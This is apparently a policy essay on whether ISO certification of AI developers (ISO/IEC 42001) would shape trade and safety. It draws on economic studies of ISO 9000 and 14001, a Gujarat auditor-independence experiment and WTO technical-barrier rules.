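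A general certificate is useful to a customer with thousands of suppliers, as GM had, because it can't inspect them all. By Nagrath's count, only about 12 developers have crossed the computing threshold for the AI Act's heaviest duties. A government can investigate 12 companies one at a time, and it would learn more from testing their models than from reading their certificates. Ordinary customers have little power over these companies. A car assembler can replace a brake hose manufacturer that refuses to get certified, but a Polish bank that wants one of the best models has only a few sellers to choose from. Most of them are in the United States and China, and the bank's business may be worth little to any of them. If the bank downloads an open model instead, it may never sign a contract in which it could require certification.

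The firms that build products on top of these models look much more like the suppliers in the ISO studies. Suppose an Indian software company sells German insurers a tool that sorts claims. It has many rivals, the insurers can't see how the tool works, and losing them would hurt its business. If they ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the company will probably get one. It may then ask for evidence from the American company whose model it uses, but that supplier is much larger than it is, whereas ISO 9000 usually spread from large firms to smaller ones.

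Buyers of AI find it hard to judge safety. They can see whether a chatbot writes good letters, but not whether it would help someone make a weapon. However, buyers demand proof only of things they care about. A bad brake hose harms the company that installs it, so car assemblers had their own reasons to want ISO 9000. The harm from a dangerous model may fall on strangers in another country. This makes AI safety more like pollution, where customers act mainly to protect their reputations and the evidence that export demand spreads certification is more mixed.

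If Berliner and Prakash are right about why firms certify, an AI developer gains most from certification when foreign buyers don't trust its home government to supervise AI. A little-known Chinese company that wants European customers might value a certificate more than a German company would. Potoski and Prakash argue that ISO 14001 is most useful to companies without a strong brand, so well-known developers such as OpenAI and Google would have less need of a certificate.

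ISO/IEC 42001 also lacks the recognition in European product law that helped ISO 9000 spread, so a buyer who mainly wants to avoid legal trouble may not ask for a certificate.

Finally, ISO 9000 had a large market from the start. In 1995 Europe still had 83% of all certificates, so exporters elsewhere faced many customers who already knew the standard. The EU has again moved first with AI, but its main requirements for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. The developers it most wants to influence also have huge markets at home. The measures of export pressure leave out domestic sales. That is reasonable for a country like Slovenia, but it could badly overstate the influence of foreign buyers on an American company.

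US organisations adopted the ISO 9000 quality standards quickly but the ISO 14001 environmental standard much more slowly. ISO 9000 certificates in the United States rose from 2,059 in 1993 to 24,987 in 1998. Around 2001, the country had 1,042 facilities certified to ISO 14001, while Japan had 5,556 despite its far smaller economy. Fear of legal consequences seems to be part of the reason. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite a survey of US firms that had certified before 1999, in which 62% said that uncertainty about how regulators would use the audit information was an obstacle, and 60% mentioned possible penalties for what they might disclose. An environmental audit is more likely than a quality audit to uncover violations that a company would rather not have in writing. An AI developer that commissions a frank audit of what its models can do would have the same worry.

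## Who gained and who lost exports as ISO 9000 spread

ISO's statistics include suppliers that got certified because a customer asked, but not those that lost an order because they couldn't afford a certificate. To find these losses, economists have studied whether a country's exports rose or fell as ISO 9000 spread among its customers.

The most detailed study is *International Standards and International Trade*, which the economists Joseph Clougherty and Michal Grajek circulated in 2012 and published in 2014. It covers exports between 91 countries in 1995, 2000 and 2005. These countries accounted for about 80% of world trade and 99% of ISO 9000 certificates. Earlier researchers had mostly counted each country's standards, which gives an obscure standard as much weight as a famous one. Clougherty and Grajek instead measured how widely firms had adopted a single standard, ISO 9000.

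### A gravity model with certificates in it

Economists usually explain trade between two countries with a gravity model, so called because it resembles Newton's law. Grajek (2004), in *Diffusion of ISO 9000 standards and international trade*, gives the simplest version:

Vᵢⱼ = A × Yᵢ × Yⱼ / Dᵢⱼ

Here Vᵢⱼ is the value of exports from country *i* to country *j*, Yᵢ and Yⱼ are the sizes of the two economies, Dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and A is a constant. Exports double if either economy doubles in size, and halve if the distance doubles. (In Clougherty and Grajek's data they fall by a little more than half.) The distance can also stand for other things that make trade harder, such as tariffs or a buyer's doubts about an unfamiliar supplier.

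Clougherty and Grajek added ISO 9000 certificates to this model. With the other influences grouped together, their equation is

ln Xᵢⱼ = a ln Sᵢ + b ln Sⱼ + c (ln Sᵢ × ln Sⱼ) + other influences

where Xᵢⱼ is exports from *i* to *j*, S is a country's number of certificates per million people, and ln is the natural logarithm, which lets the equation relate percentage changes to one another. The other influences include GDP, population, distance, trade agreements, and transport and telephone networks.

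The coefficient *a* measures the effect of certification in the exporting country. It is positive if certificates make that country's goods easier to sell, either because firms have improved or because buyers trust them more.

The coefficient *b* measures the effect of certification in the importing country, which could be positive or negative. When Australian firms adopt ISO 9000, foreign suppliers can read one document to learn what those firms want, but the suppliers may also have to reorganise their work and pay for an audit. If *b* is negative, the burden on suppliers outweighs the benefit.

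The coefficient *c* measures what happens when both countries have many certificates. Certified firms keep similar records and use the same terms, so they can more easily understand how each other works. Clougherty and Grajek compare ISO 9000 to a language, which is of little use to someone whose trading partners don't speak it.

In the preferred version, *a* is 0.11 and *b* and *c* are both about 0.04, though *b* is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On these figures alone, no country was losing exports by 2005, because more certificates in an importing country raised its imports from any country with at least 0.31 certificates per million people. Malawi had the fewest, at 0.68.

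The losses appear only when the model allows for competition between exporters. Suppose certification makes it much easier for Australian firms to buy from Britain and slightly easier to buy from Guatemala. Some of them will switch from Guatemalan suppliers to British ones, although buying from Guatemala has not become any harder. For an importer with a small share of the world economy, the formula in the study's appendix then reduces to approximately

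b + c × (ln Sᵢ − L)

where L is the world average of ln S, weighted by GDP. This is the percentage change in *i*'s exports to *j* when *j* has 1% more certificates. It depends on how the exporter compares with the rest of the world, and it turns negative when the exporter has less than about a third as many certificates per head as that average implies.

### Gains for Britain and losses for Guatemala

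Clougherty and Grajek illustrate the results by asking what would happen if Australia had had 10% more certificates in 2005.

| Trading partner | Certificates per million people, 2005 | Change in its exports to Australia | Change in its imports from Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 757 | +1.0% | +1.6% |
| United States | 149 | +0.4% | +1.0% |
| Mexico | 28 | −0.3% | +0.4% |
| Guatemala | 2.4 | −1.2% | −0.6% |

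The break-even point for exports to Australia is about 55 certificates per million people, between the levels of Mexico and the United States. Jordan and Thailand were close to it. The percentages look small because they reflect a small change in certification, which often grew much faster. If Australia's certificates had doubled, the same estimate would imply about 8% fewer imports from Guatemala.

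On average across all pairs of countries, exports rose by about 0.75% when the exporter had 10% more ISO 9000 certificates and by 0.24% when the importer did. These averages count every pair equally, however little it trades, but most of the largest traders gained, so total trade probably rose too.

For 46 of the 91 countries, however, exports to the average partner fell when that partner adopted ISO 9000. All 46 were developing countries or former communist countries in transition. When a partner's certificates rose by 10%, Sudan's exports to that partner fell by 2.1%, the largest loss, and Bangladesh's fell by 1.9%, while Britain's rose by 1.3%. The 46 countries did benefit from their own certificates. In almost every country, 10% more certificates meant about 0.5% more exports, although the United States gained almost 1.5%.

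A country could also stop losing exports as it gained more certificates. The average effect on China's exports over the decade is slightly negative, but by 2005 China had 110 certificates per million people, about twice the break-even level in the Australian example.

Each estimate measures how a change in certification in one importing country affects sales there. Guatemalan goods that don't sell in Australia may sell elsewhere, so the study shows that countries with few certificates lost sales in particular markets, but not that their total exports fell.

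### Fortress Europe, or just an early start?

Of the 30 countries whose exports gained most when their trading partners adopted ISO 9000, 22 were European. Clougherty and Grajek take this as some support for the idea of a "Fortress Europe", in which the EU uses standards to increase trade among its members and keep out competitors. They compare the result to the standardization unions in Gandal and Shy's model.

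Their evidence includes the CE mark, which a manufacturer needs to sell certain products in Europe, mostly ones that affect public safety. The requirement took effect at various dates between 1992 and 1995. EU law offers several procedures for proving that a product qualifies, and most of them drew on ISO 9000, so a firm with an ISO certificate could get the mark more easily. Having the mark did not help a firm get the certificate. Clougherty and Grajek also cite a book by David Hanson on the EU's influence within ISO. Each EU member has its own vote, while the United States has only one. Europeans usually chair the technical committees, and the drafters often ignore American comments.

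This shows that Europe had the means to shape the standard and a reason to do so, but the trade estimates don't show that it kept anyone out deliberately. The equation uses the same three coefficients for every importing country, so it can't be used to test whether European certificates were a bigger obstacle to outsiders than Australian ones. The other eight countries in the top 30 were Singapore, Israel, Australia, New Zealand, Hong Kong, Japan, Canada and South Korea, and none of them needed Europe's permission to certify its firms. Bulgaria, Latvia and Lithuania joined the EU during the 2000s but were among the 46 losers.

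A simpler explanation is that European firms certified first, for the reasons given earlier, and that certified firms then preferred to deal with one another. Grajek had already found signs of this preference in 2004. This can happen without any official intending it, since an Australian manufacturer that drops an uncertified Guatemalan supplier may only want to spend less time checking deliveries. The Guatemalan firm is free to adopt the same standard, but the certificate may cost it more than the order is worth. According to figures Grajek reports, a factory with 100 workers could expect to spend $50,000, and American sites took 9 to 28 months to get certified. More than a third of those sites failed their first audit.

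ISO 9000 put some exporters at a disadvantage, even though a single international standard is the obvious remedy for incompatible national rules. But the alternatives may be worse for poor exporters. Clougherty and Grajek cite a World Bank study by Czubala, Shepherd and Wilson, which found that EU standards reduced imports from Africa, but that those aligned with ISO standards reduced them less.

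### Can ISO 14000 separate cause from effect?

Foreign customers often demand certificates, so high exports can cause certification as well as result from it. Clougherty and Grajek tried to isolate the effect of certification on trade with an instrument, a measure that is related to ISO 9000 adoption but has no other connection with exports. They used the number of ISO 14000 environmental certificates in each country. Countries with competent auditors tend to have many certificates of both kinds. They also argued that firms seek environmental certificates mainly because of domestic environmental policy, not trade. If that is right, the part of ISO 9000 adoption that ISO 14000 predicts is not a result of exports, so its relationship with exports must reflect the effect of certification.

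The research on ISO 14001 makes this hard to accept. In its defense, Clougherty and Grajek cite Prakash and Potoski's finding that a country's overall level of exports did not affect its environmental certificates. But Prakash and Potoski also found that the destination of exports did matter, and a gravity model explains trade between pairs of countries.

Other studies also link exports to certification. Neumayer and Perkins (2004), in *What explains the uneven take-up of ISO 14001 at the global level?*, found more certificates per head in countries that exported more to the EU and Japan relative to GDP. When they left out developed countries, the effect remained for Japan but not for the EU. They also note that Corbett and Kirsch had found a link between exports and ISO 14001. Clougherty and Grajek cite Corbett and Kirsch to show that ISO 9000 and ISO 14001 certificates go together. Berliner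 and Prakash found export pressure in poorly governed countries, and Liston-Heyes and Heyes concluded that exports still have an effect after correcting for publication bias.

An environmental certificate may also affect trade directly, which an instrument shouldn't do. Blyde (2025) studied firms in Ecuador and found that an ISO 14001 certificate made a firm more likely to start exporting but did not increase how much exporters sold.

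If foreign customers ask for both certificates, the instrument leaves in some of the reverse causation it was meant to remove. Clougherty and Grajek would then probably overestimate how much certification helps trade between countries that both have a lot of it, and therefore how far other countries fall behind. Without the instrument, *c* drops from 0.04 to 0.01 in their preferred version, which would shrink the gap between Britain and Guatemala in the Australian example from 2.2 percentage points to about 0.6.

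The instrument has two more technical problems. The world had only 257 ISO 14001 certificates in 1995, so it contains little information about the first of the study's three years. Clougherty and Grajek also used it to predict differences in ISO 9000 adoption between countries, although their preferred version studies changes over time. They did this because the instrument became much weaker once they removed lasting differences between countries.

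The list of losers has changed as well. In *ISO 9000* (2009), an earlier version of the study, Clougherty and Grajek named the United States and Mexico as countries for which the standard was a barrier, but in the 2012 version the United States gains. In a 2004 paper, Grajek used no instrumental variable, because tests suggested that none was necessary, and found that certification in the importing country helped exporters in general.

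The evidence that a country's own certificates raised its exports is stronger than the evidence that its competitors lost exports. Clougherty and Grajek estimated their equation in twelve ways, six with the instrument and six without, and the effect of a country's own certificates was positive and statistically significant every time. The coefficient *c*, on which the losses mostly depend, was significant in five of the six versions with the instrument but only two of the six without it. Potoski and Prakash (2009), in *Information Asymmetries as Trade Barriers*, also found that countries with more ISO 9000 certificates exported more. Their data covered 140 countries from 1994 to 2004, and the link was strongest for developing countries. Certification probably helped the exporters that obtained it. It is plausible that their uncertified competitors lost sales, but nobody has a reliable figure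 for how much.

### When buyers don't trust the auditor

A country that wants to catch up needs auditors whom buyers trust, as well as certificates. *The effects of cooperation in accreditation on international trade* (Blind, Mangelsdorf and Pohlisch, 2018) describes a case study of surgical instrument makers in Pakistan. The firms had ISO certificates, but their multinational customers kept monitoring quality themselves, partly because nobody effectively supervised the local certification bodies.

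Accreditation is supposed to solve this. Blind and colleagues studied the mutual recognition arrangement between accreditation bodies, which IAF ran until the January 2026 merger. Sixteen bodies signed it in 1998, and 78 had signed by April 2017. The researchers used a gravity model much like the one above, with data for 1999 to 2012, to test whether ISO 9000 increased a country's trade more if its accreditation body belonged to the arrangement. They counted OECD members as developed countries and all others as developing.

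Recognition made a large difference to trade between developing countries. By the study's coefficients, when the importing country had 50 certificates per million people, 10% more certificates in the exporting country went with about 2.6% more exports if neither country belonged to the arrangement, about 5% more if only the exporter did, and about 3.5% more if both did. Oddly, the increase was smaller when both countries belonged than when only the exporter did. One explanation Blind and colleagues suggest is that producers in these countries may already have reached a similar quality and begun to compete on price, but they don't test this.

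For exports from developing to developed countries, the estimated benefit of recognition was about half as large and could easily be due to chance. Blind and colleagues think that companies in rich countries have other ways to check their suppliers, such as their own company standards. But Blind, Mangelsdorf and Wilson earlier found that in food, drink and tobacco, mutual recognition was especially helpful for reaching high-income markets, so the value of recognition may vary a lot between products.

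None of this directly tests whether accreditation protects countries from the losses that Clougherty and Grajek describe. Blind and colleagues found no sign that certification in rich countries kept out goods from poor ones, with or without recognition. This conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to, because Clougherty and Grajek's estimate of *b* was also close to zero, and the losses they found came from competition between exporters, for which Blind and colleagues give no separate figures. The later study does suggest that recognition helps a developing country get more out of its certificates, at least when it sells to other developing countries.

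That conclusion needs some caution too, because Blind and colleagues used ISO 14000 certificates as their instrument for the same reasons. They also treated every certificate from a member country as equally credible, although accreditation is not compulsory.

### Countries that lack AI auditors

Suppose Australian clinics begin to prefer software from companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A British company can hire an auditor in its own city, but a Guatemalan company with equally safe software may find that no certification body in its country can audit AI management. It would then have to bring in a foreign auditor and perhaps pay for translation, probably with fewer customers over whom to spread the cost. The clinics might then choose the British product, even though no one in Australia or at ISO meant to exclude Guatemalan companies.

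If the ISO 9000 pattern holds, the harm to a country's exports depends on how far it is behind its competitors in AI certification. Not having a certificate matters little while few companies anywhere have one, but it matters more as rivals in other countries get certified. This gives governments some time to prepare, though training auditors also takes time.

Besides trained auditors, a country would need an accreditation body to check them, and foreign buyers would have to trust that body. Blind and colleagues recommend technical assistance for accreditation bodies in developing countries, and the case for it looks at least as strong for AI, where so few people have the skills. Foreign experts could train AI assessors much as they trained the Kyrgyz Republic's aviation officials. Neighbouring countries could also share an accreditation body instead of each recruiting its own specialists.

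Certification by a recognised auditor might still not get a supplier into the richest markets. A German hospital group may insist on its own tests however good a Kenyan supplier's certificate is, just as the multinationals kept inspecting surgical instruments from Pakistan. The supplier would then pay for both the certificate and the tests.

The losses could be smaller for AI than for the goods in these studies, because an auditor can examine much of a software company's work from abroad but has to visit a factory that makes brake hoses. They could also be larger, because a buyer can replace a foreign software supplier without waiting for a shipment, so companies without a certificate might lose customers faster.

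## Does certification change what firms do?

A customer who switches to a certified supplier benefits only if certified firms work differently from the rest. In their review, Castka and Corbett give a "heavily qualified 'yes'" to the question of whether ISO 9000 (quality) and ISO 14000 (environmental) improve performance, with stronger evidence for ISO 9000. Firms also implement the standards to different degrees, so a modest average effect can reflect large changes at some firms and none at others. The environmental evidence is probably more relevant to AI, because pollution, like a dangerous model, can harm people who never bought the product.

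### Legal compliance in American factories

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared how often 3,709 US industrial facilities broke air pollution rules. By December 2001, 151 of them had ISO 14001 certificates. The study counted the months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance, either for an air pollutant or for the procedures in its permit.

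Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified facilities 12.5% of the time. This small gap is hard to interpret because facilities choose whether to certify. A well-run facility might find certification easy and would have obeyed the law anyway. A facility in trouble with regulators might certify to repair its reputation, which would make the standard look useless even if it helped.

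Potoski and Prakash dealt with this in two steps. They first estimated how likely each facility was to certify, based on its size, emissions, past violations and inspections, its state's laws, and its neighbours' education. They then estimated how certification affected compliance, controlling for the facility's record in 1995 and 1996 and adjusting for unmeasured factors that might influence both. To help separate certification's effect from the influence of those factors, they assumed that a facility's emissions affect whether it certifies but don't directly affect whether it obeys the law. They reasoned that US air rules mostly specify equipment and record-keeping, not how much a facility may emit.

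After these adjustments, certification reduced the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which Potoski and Prakash describe as about 7%, or 25 days a year. If that is right, the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without their certificates, far more than the uncertified ones. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the statistical adjustment rather than the unadjusted difference between the two groups.

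That is possible, since the facilities most likely to certify had middling records and inspectors visited them more often. But the estimated size of the effect is reliable only if the adjustment is right, and the assumption about emissions is questionable because a plant that emits more may also have more equipment to maintain. The direction of the effect is more certain, because certified facilities also did better in simpler models that controlled for their past records.

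Certification could improve legal compliance in two ways. Some firms break the law because they don't know what it requires, and ISO 14001 requires them to find out. Others break it deliberately, and an outside audit may make that harder. Potoski and Prakash offer these explanations only as conjecture. They also didn't know which other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined.

Those programmes had mixed results. Potoski and Prakash cite research on Responsible Care, a chemical industry scheme that also requires environmental management and threatens to expel members that fall short. The scheme did not appear to reduce members' emissions. US electricity companies that promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions cut them no more than companies that made no promise. But firms that joined 33/50, another government programme, significantly reduced their releases of the chemicals it targeted.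 A specific target may help, but the electricity companies also had one.

### Cleaner air where laws were weaker

A factory can reduce its violations by installing the right equipment and keeping better records, without necessarily polluting less. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) looks at pollution itself, using data from 159 countries between 1991 and 2005. It found that ISO 14001 certification reduced sulphur dioxide emissions in countries with less strict environmental rules but had no effect in countries with strict ones. Water pollution, for which it had data on 73 countries, did not fall with certification in either group.

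This complicates Potoski and Prakash's 2005 suggestion that voluntary standards might work only alongside stringent regulation. The two results are compatible if certification helps firms obey strict laws and go beyond lax ones. Where the law is strict, firms may already have made most of the affordable cuts in emissions. However, the studies don't test the same thing, since one measured violations at American facilities and the other pollution in whole countries. National figures also can't show that the certified factories were the ones that polluted less.

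The result for air is encouraging for people who hope that trade will raise standards, because export demand seems to have promoted ISO 14001 certification mainly in countries with weak control of corruption. Many of these countries probably have lax environmental rules too.

The result for water is less encouraging. Potoski and Prakash argue that this is because firms use certification strategically and concentrate on reducing pollution that outsiders can see. AI developers might do the same. In a country without AI laws, certification might make chatbots more polite, which every user would notice, without making them less dangerous.

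### Certified firms that change little

ISO 14001 makes symbolic adoption fairly easy. A firm must commit to obeying the law, but it can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved. Potoski and Prakash also found no apparent mechanism in the standard for punishing firms that fall short, although auditors return every year.

How seriously a firm takes the standard may depend on its customers. *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) found that certified firms in China decided how fully to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties the firms expected.

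If a Swedish clothing company requires a certificate from a Chinese dye works and never asks about it again, the dye works can satisfy the company most cheaply by writing a manual and preparing its staff for the annual audit. But if the company visits without warning and cancels orders when it finds untreated waste, the dye works has to treat its waste.

This creates a problem for certification as a condition of trade. Customers ask for certificates partly so that they can stop inspecting suppliers themselves, but suppliers may follow the standard properly only if those inspections continue. Outside auditors are supposed to inspect on the customers' behalf, but the suppliers choose and pay them.

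### An experiment on who pays the auditor

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when firms no longer choose or pay their auditors. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants in its more polluting industries to hire outside auditors, who measure the plants' pollution and report to the state's Pollution Control Board. On paper, auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licences for false reports.

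*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Auditors could hardly have taken all the required samples at that price.

Working with the Board, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a package of changes and left the other 240 under the existing system. They assigned each of the 233 plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work with a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the readings without warning the plant. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter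 earned 35,000.

The repeat readings showed how much auditors had been inventing. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, and nearly three quarters of their readings fell just below it. When the engineering colleges measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit.

The table compares the two systems across all the pollutants. The standard deviation in the last row measures how widely readings vary between plants.

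| | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |
| Average gap between reported and repeat readings, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | 0.09 too low |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported fewer plants as compliant under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

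Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the measurable improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The proportion of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

The Board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest audit was therefore much riskier for a plant far over the limit than for one slightly over it.

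The evidence on reporting is stronger than the evidence on pollution, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the measured difference in pollution. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, including those plants' long records of violations.

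The experiment also can't show which changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Accuracy bonuses probably helped, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonuses began. Random assignment might do little if the fee didn't cover the work, and repeat checks might do little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might have started to collude with the auditors.

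Gujarat revised its audit rules in 2015 to require auditors to be assigned at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that their reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the resulting drop in pollution was worth about $7,300. They knew of no other audit market in which firms didn't hire their own auditors. Firms seeking ISO 14001 certification also hire their own, and although accreditation bodies observe some of these audits, the firms still pay for them.

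### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the management cycle of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 to AI. If an AI system could seriously affect individuals or society, the organisation must also assess that impact. Dhiman counts 38 controls in an annex to the standard, grouped under nine objectives and covering areas including data, human oversight, security and suppliers. The organisation lists the controls it has adopted in a Statement of Applicability. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a further audit each year.

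Suppose a company that sells hiring software applies for a certificate. The auditor might ask for its assessment of how the software could harm job applicants, the name of the manager who approved it and the records of any complaints. If the company's procedures require a monthly check for bias, the auditor would look for evidence that staff carried out the checks and acted on the results. The auditor would not normally run thousands of applications through the software to test it for bias.

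For developers of advanced models, the most important gap in this kind of audit is that the standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities. A developer could assess the risk that its model would help someone make a biological weapon, judge the risk acceptable by its own criteria and document the decision properly. The certificate would show that the developer had a process for making such decisions, but not that the decision was right. Dhiman acknowledges that the standard's general controls deal only partly with general-purpose models and with AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

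The process can still be useful. A developer that keeps good records can find out more quickly why a model failed, and one that has named a responsible manager is less likely to leave a warning unanswered. ISO 14001 may have helped American factories fix similar failures caused by ignorance and disorganisation.

Researchers won't be able to measure the effects of ISO/IEC 42001 as thoroughly for some time. The standard appeared in December 2023, so by early December 2026 no certificate had completed a three-year term. Potoski and Prakash also had government records of violations from before and after ISO 14001. Researchers will have no such records for high-risk AI in Europe until the AI Act's requirements take effect, starting in December 2027.

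### Why the certificate doesn't prove legal compliance

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation, while most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to each system separately. A bank might develop ten AI systems and use one to decide who gets a loan. One certificate could cover the management of all ten, but the Act would require technical documentation, logs and evidence of accuracy for the loan system in particular. A good company-wide policy on data quality would not show that the loan system's training data were suitable.

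The Act and the standard also treat risk differently. The loan system is high-risk in law because credit scoring is on the Act's list. The bank's own assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 considers the system in its setting and may find little danger. Dhiman recommends recording both results, so that a favourable internal assessment doesn't lead the company to overlook a legal duty.

Legal compliance isn't necessarily better proof of safety than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Critics cited by Dhiman object that the Act relies heavily on companies' assessments of their own systems. When a company assesses itself, legal compliance might not involve an outside auditor, while the certificate would, so a careful buyer could reasonably want both.

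Governments can also give the standard legal weight without requiring better results. Colorado's original AI law allowed companies to cite ISO/IEC 42001 as part of a legal defence, though the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. A rule like this encourages companies to adopt the standard, but it also encourages them to collect documents that would help them in court, and these may not help them find a dangerous fault.

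### When is it worth fixing a fault?

Suppose a developer knows about a fault that harms other people but costs the developer nothing unless someone finds it. If the developer cares only about money, it will fix the fault when

r × a × L > C

where r is the chance that an audit reports the fault, a is the chance that a regulator or customer acts on the report, L is what the developer would then lose, and C is the cost of the repair. In the table, which uses invented figures, the repair costs $2 million and the possible loss is $10 million.

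| Arrangement | r | a | Expected loss | Does the developer fix the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hires a lenient auditor | 0.1 | 0.7 | $0.7 million | No |
| An independent auditor tests the model | 0.8 | 0.7 | $5.6 million | Yes |
| An independent auditor tests it, but others seldom act on the report | 0.8 | 0.1 | $0.8 million | No |
| An independent auditor has no reliable test for the fault | 0.2 | 0.7 | $1.4 million | No |

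Paying auditors independently and rechecking their work raises r, as it did in Gujarat. But this does little good if nobody acts on the reports, and auditors also need something definite to measure.

Even if the developer's own government imposes no penalty, the importing country can impose one by refusing to admit a model that fails an honest test, so that the developer loses sales there. This could matter most in countries with weak regulators, where ISO 14001 seems to have reduced air pollution. A single foreign customer could have a similar effect if it was important enough to the developer and did its own checks. Neither has much influence over a developer that earns little abroad, because L would then be small.

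A domestic regulator has some advantages over both. It can enter the developer's offices, question staff and examine models before they go on sale. Good regulators may also make certification more common. *Public authority and private rules* argues that firms under heavy regulatory pressure are more likely to seek ISO certificates where regulatory institutions work well.

Governments could apply much of the Gujarat design to AI. Developers could pay fees into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. Each assignment might need to last several years, because learning how a developer's systems work takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest multi-year assignments for financial audits, where an auditor has to learn a client's books. A second team could repeat some of the tests without warning. In Gujarat, plants knew when the auditors were coming and could run their pollution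 controls that day. An AI developer could give auditors a safer version of its model than the one it sells, so the second team should test the version that customers use.

A public body could pay auditors according to how closely their results match a second team's. This would be easiest for products such as hiring software, because both teams can run the same applications through it and compare the error rates for different groups of applicants. It would be much harder for management systems, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a procedure is good enough. For dangerous capabilities, the second team might get a different result because it asked better questions, and docking the first team's pay would then punish it for the weakness of the available tests.

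## Can trade law tell a safety measure from protection?

A country that refuses an untested AI model may be protecting its residents, its own developers or both. The foreign company that loses the sale can't bring a case under world trade law, but its government can. Many of the legal tests for such a case come from the TBT Agreement, and a WTO panel applies them mainly to how the rule is written and how it works in practice. Officials' motives are hard to prove, and a panel can often decide a case without determining what they were.

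### The tests in order

Suppose Australia bars brake hoses that burst below a certain pressure, and Thailand complains that the rule shuts out its manufacturers.

Thailand must first show that the rule is a technical regulation. The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, set three conditions for this in disputes over asbestos and sardines (da Fonseca Azevedo, *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, 2024). The rule must apply to an identifiable product, specify characteristics of that product and be compulsory. A rule setting a minimum bursting pressure meets all three.

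Article 2.1 forbids Australia to treat Thai hoses less favourably than "like" hoses from Australia or anywhere else. Roughly speaking, products are alike if they compete for the same buyers. Showing that more Thai hoses fail the test isn't enough for Thailand to win, because the panel also considers whether the harm to Thai firms comes entirely from a legitimate distinction between products, which Australia applies even-handedly. Weak hoses are dangerous wherever they come from, so the pressure limit should comply with Article 2.1. It probably wouldn't if Australia exempted one weak type of hose that only Australian factories made.

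Under Article 2.2, a rule must not restrict trade more than is necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. Legitimate aims include national security, preventing deception, and protecting health, safety and the environment. A panel weighs how much the rule contributes to its aim, how much trade it restricts and how serious the harm would be without it. Thailand would normally have to propose an alternative that restricts trade less, is reasonably available to Australia and protects drivers just as well. Australia decides how safe it wants its roads to be, so Thailand can't win by arguing that a few more accidents would be acceptable.

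Article 2.4 requires governments to base their regulations on relevant international standards where these would work. Under Article 2.5, a rule that follows such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. In a dispute over Australia's plain packaging for tobacco, however, the panel held that a government claiming this presumption must prove that it qualifies, da Fonseca Azevedo reports. Its rule must pursue one of the aims named in the agreement, and must accord with the standard rather than borrow parts of it. The guidelines that Australia relied on, from an international treaty on tobacco, did not count as a standard.

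Article 5 covers conformity assessment. Thai firms must be able to get their hoses tested on terms no worse than those for Australian firms, and the procedure can't be stricter than necessary to give Australia adequate confidence in the result. If a manufacturer changes the hose, Australia may recheck only what the change makes necessary. Under Article 6, governments should accept foreign test results "whenever possible", but Australia has to accept Thai results only if it is satisfied that the Thai tests are as reliable as its own.

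### Who can write an international standard

The WTO's agreement on food safety names the bodies whose standards count as international, but the TBT Agreement does not. *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) describes the resulting tension between governments' obligation to use international standards and their having some freedom to choose which one and how to use it.

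In 2000 the TBT Committee, where all WTO members discuss these rules, adopted Six Principles for the development of international standards. McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, call this arguably the committee's most important decision. The principles work as follows:

- **Transparency:** the standards body makes its plans, drafts and results easy to obtain, and leaves time for comments.
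- **Openness:** organisations from every WTO member can take part, at every stage, without discrimination.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** the process doesn't favour a particular country or supplier, and the drafters try to reconcile opposing views.
- **Effectiveness and relevance:** the standard meets a real regulatory or market need and keeps up with science and technology.
- **Coherence:** the body avoids duplicating or contradicting the work of other international bodies.
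- **Development dimension:** the body looks for ways to help developing countries take part.

Weiss (2016) concludes that the process of developing a standard, not the name of the organisation, makes it international. This reading benefits ASTM International, the American standards body that published the article, because it lets a body based in one country compete with ISO.

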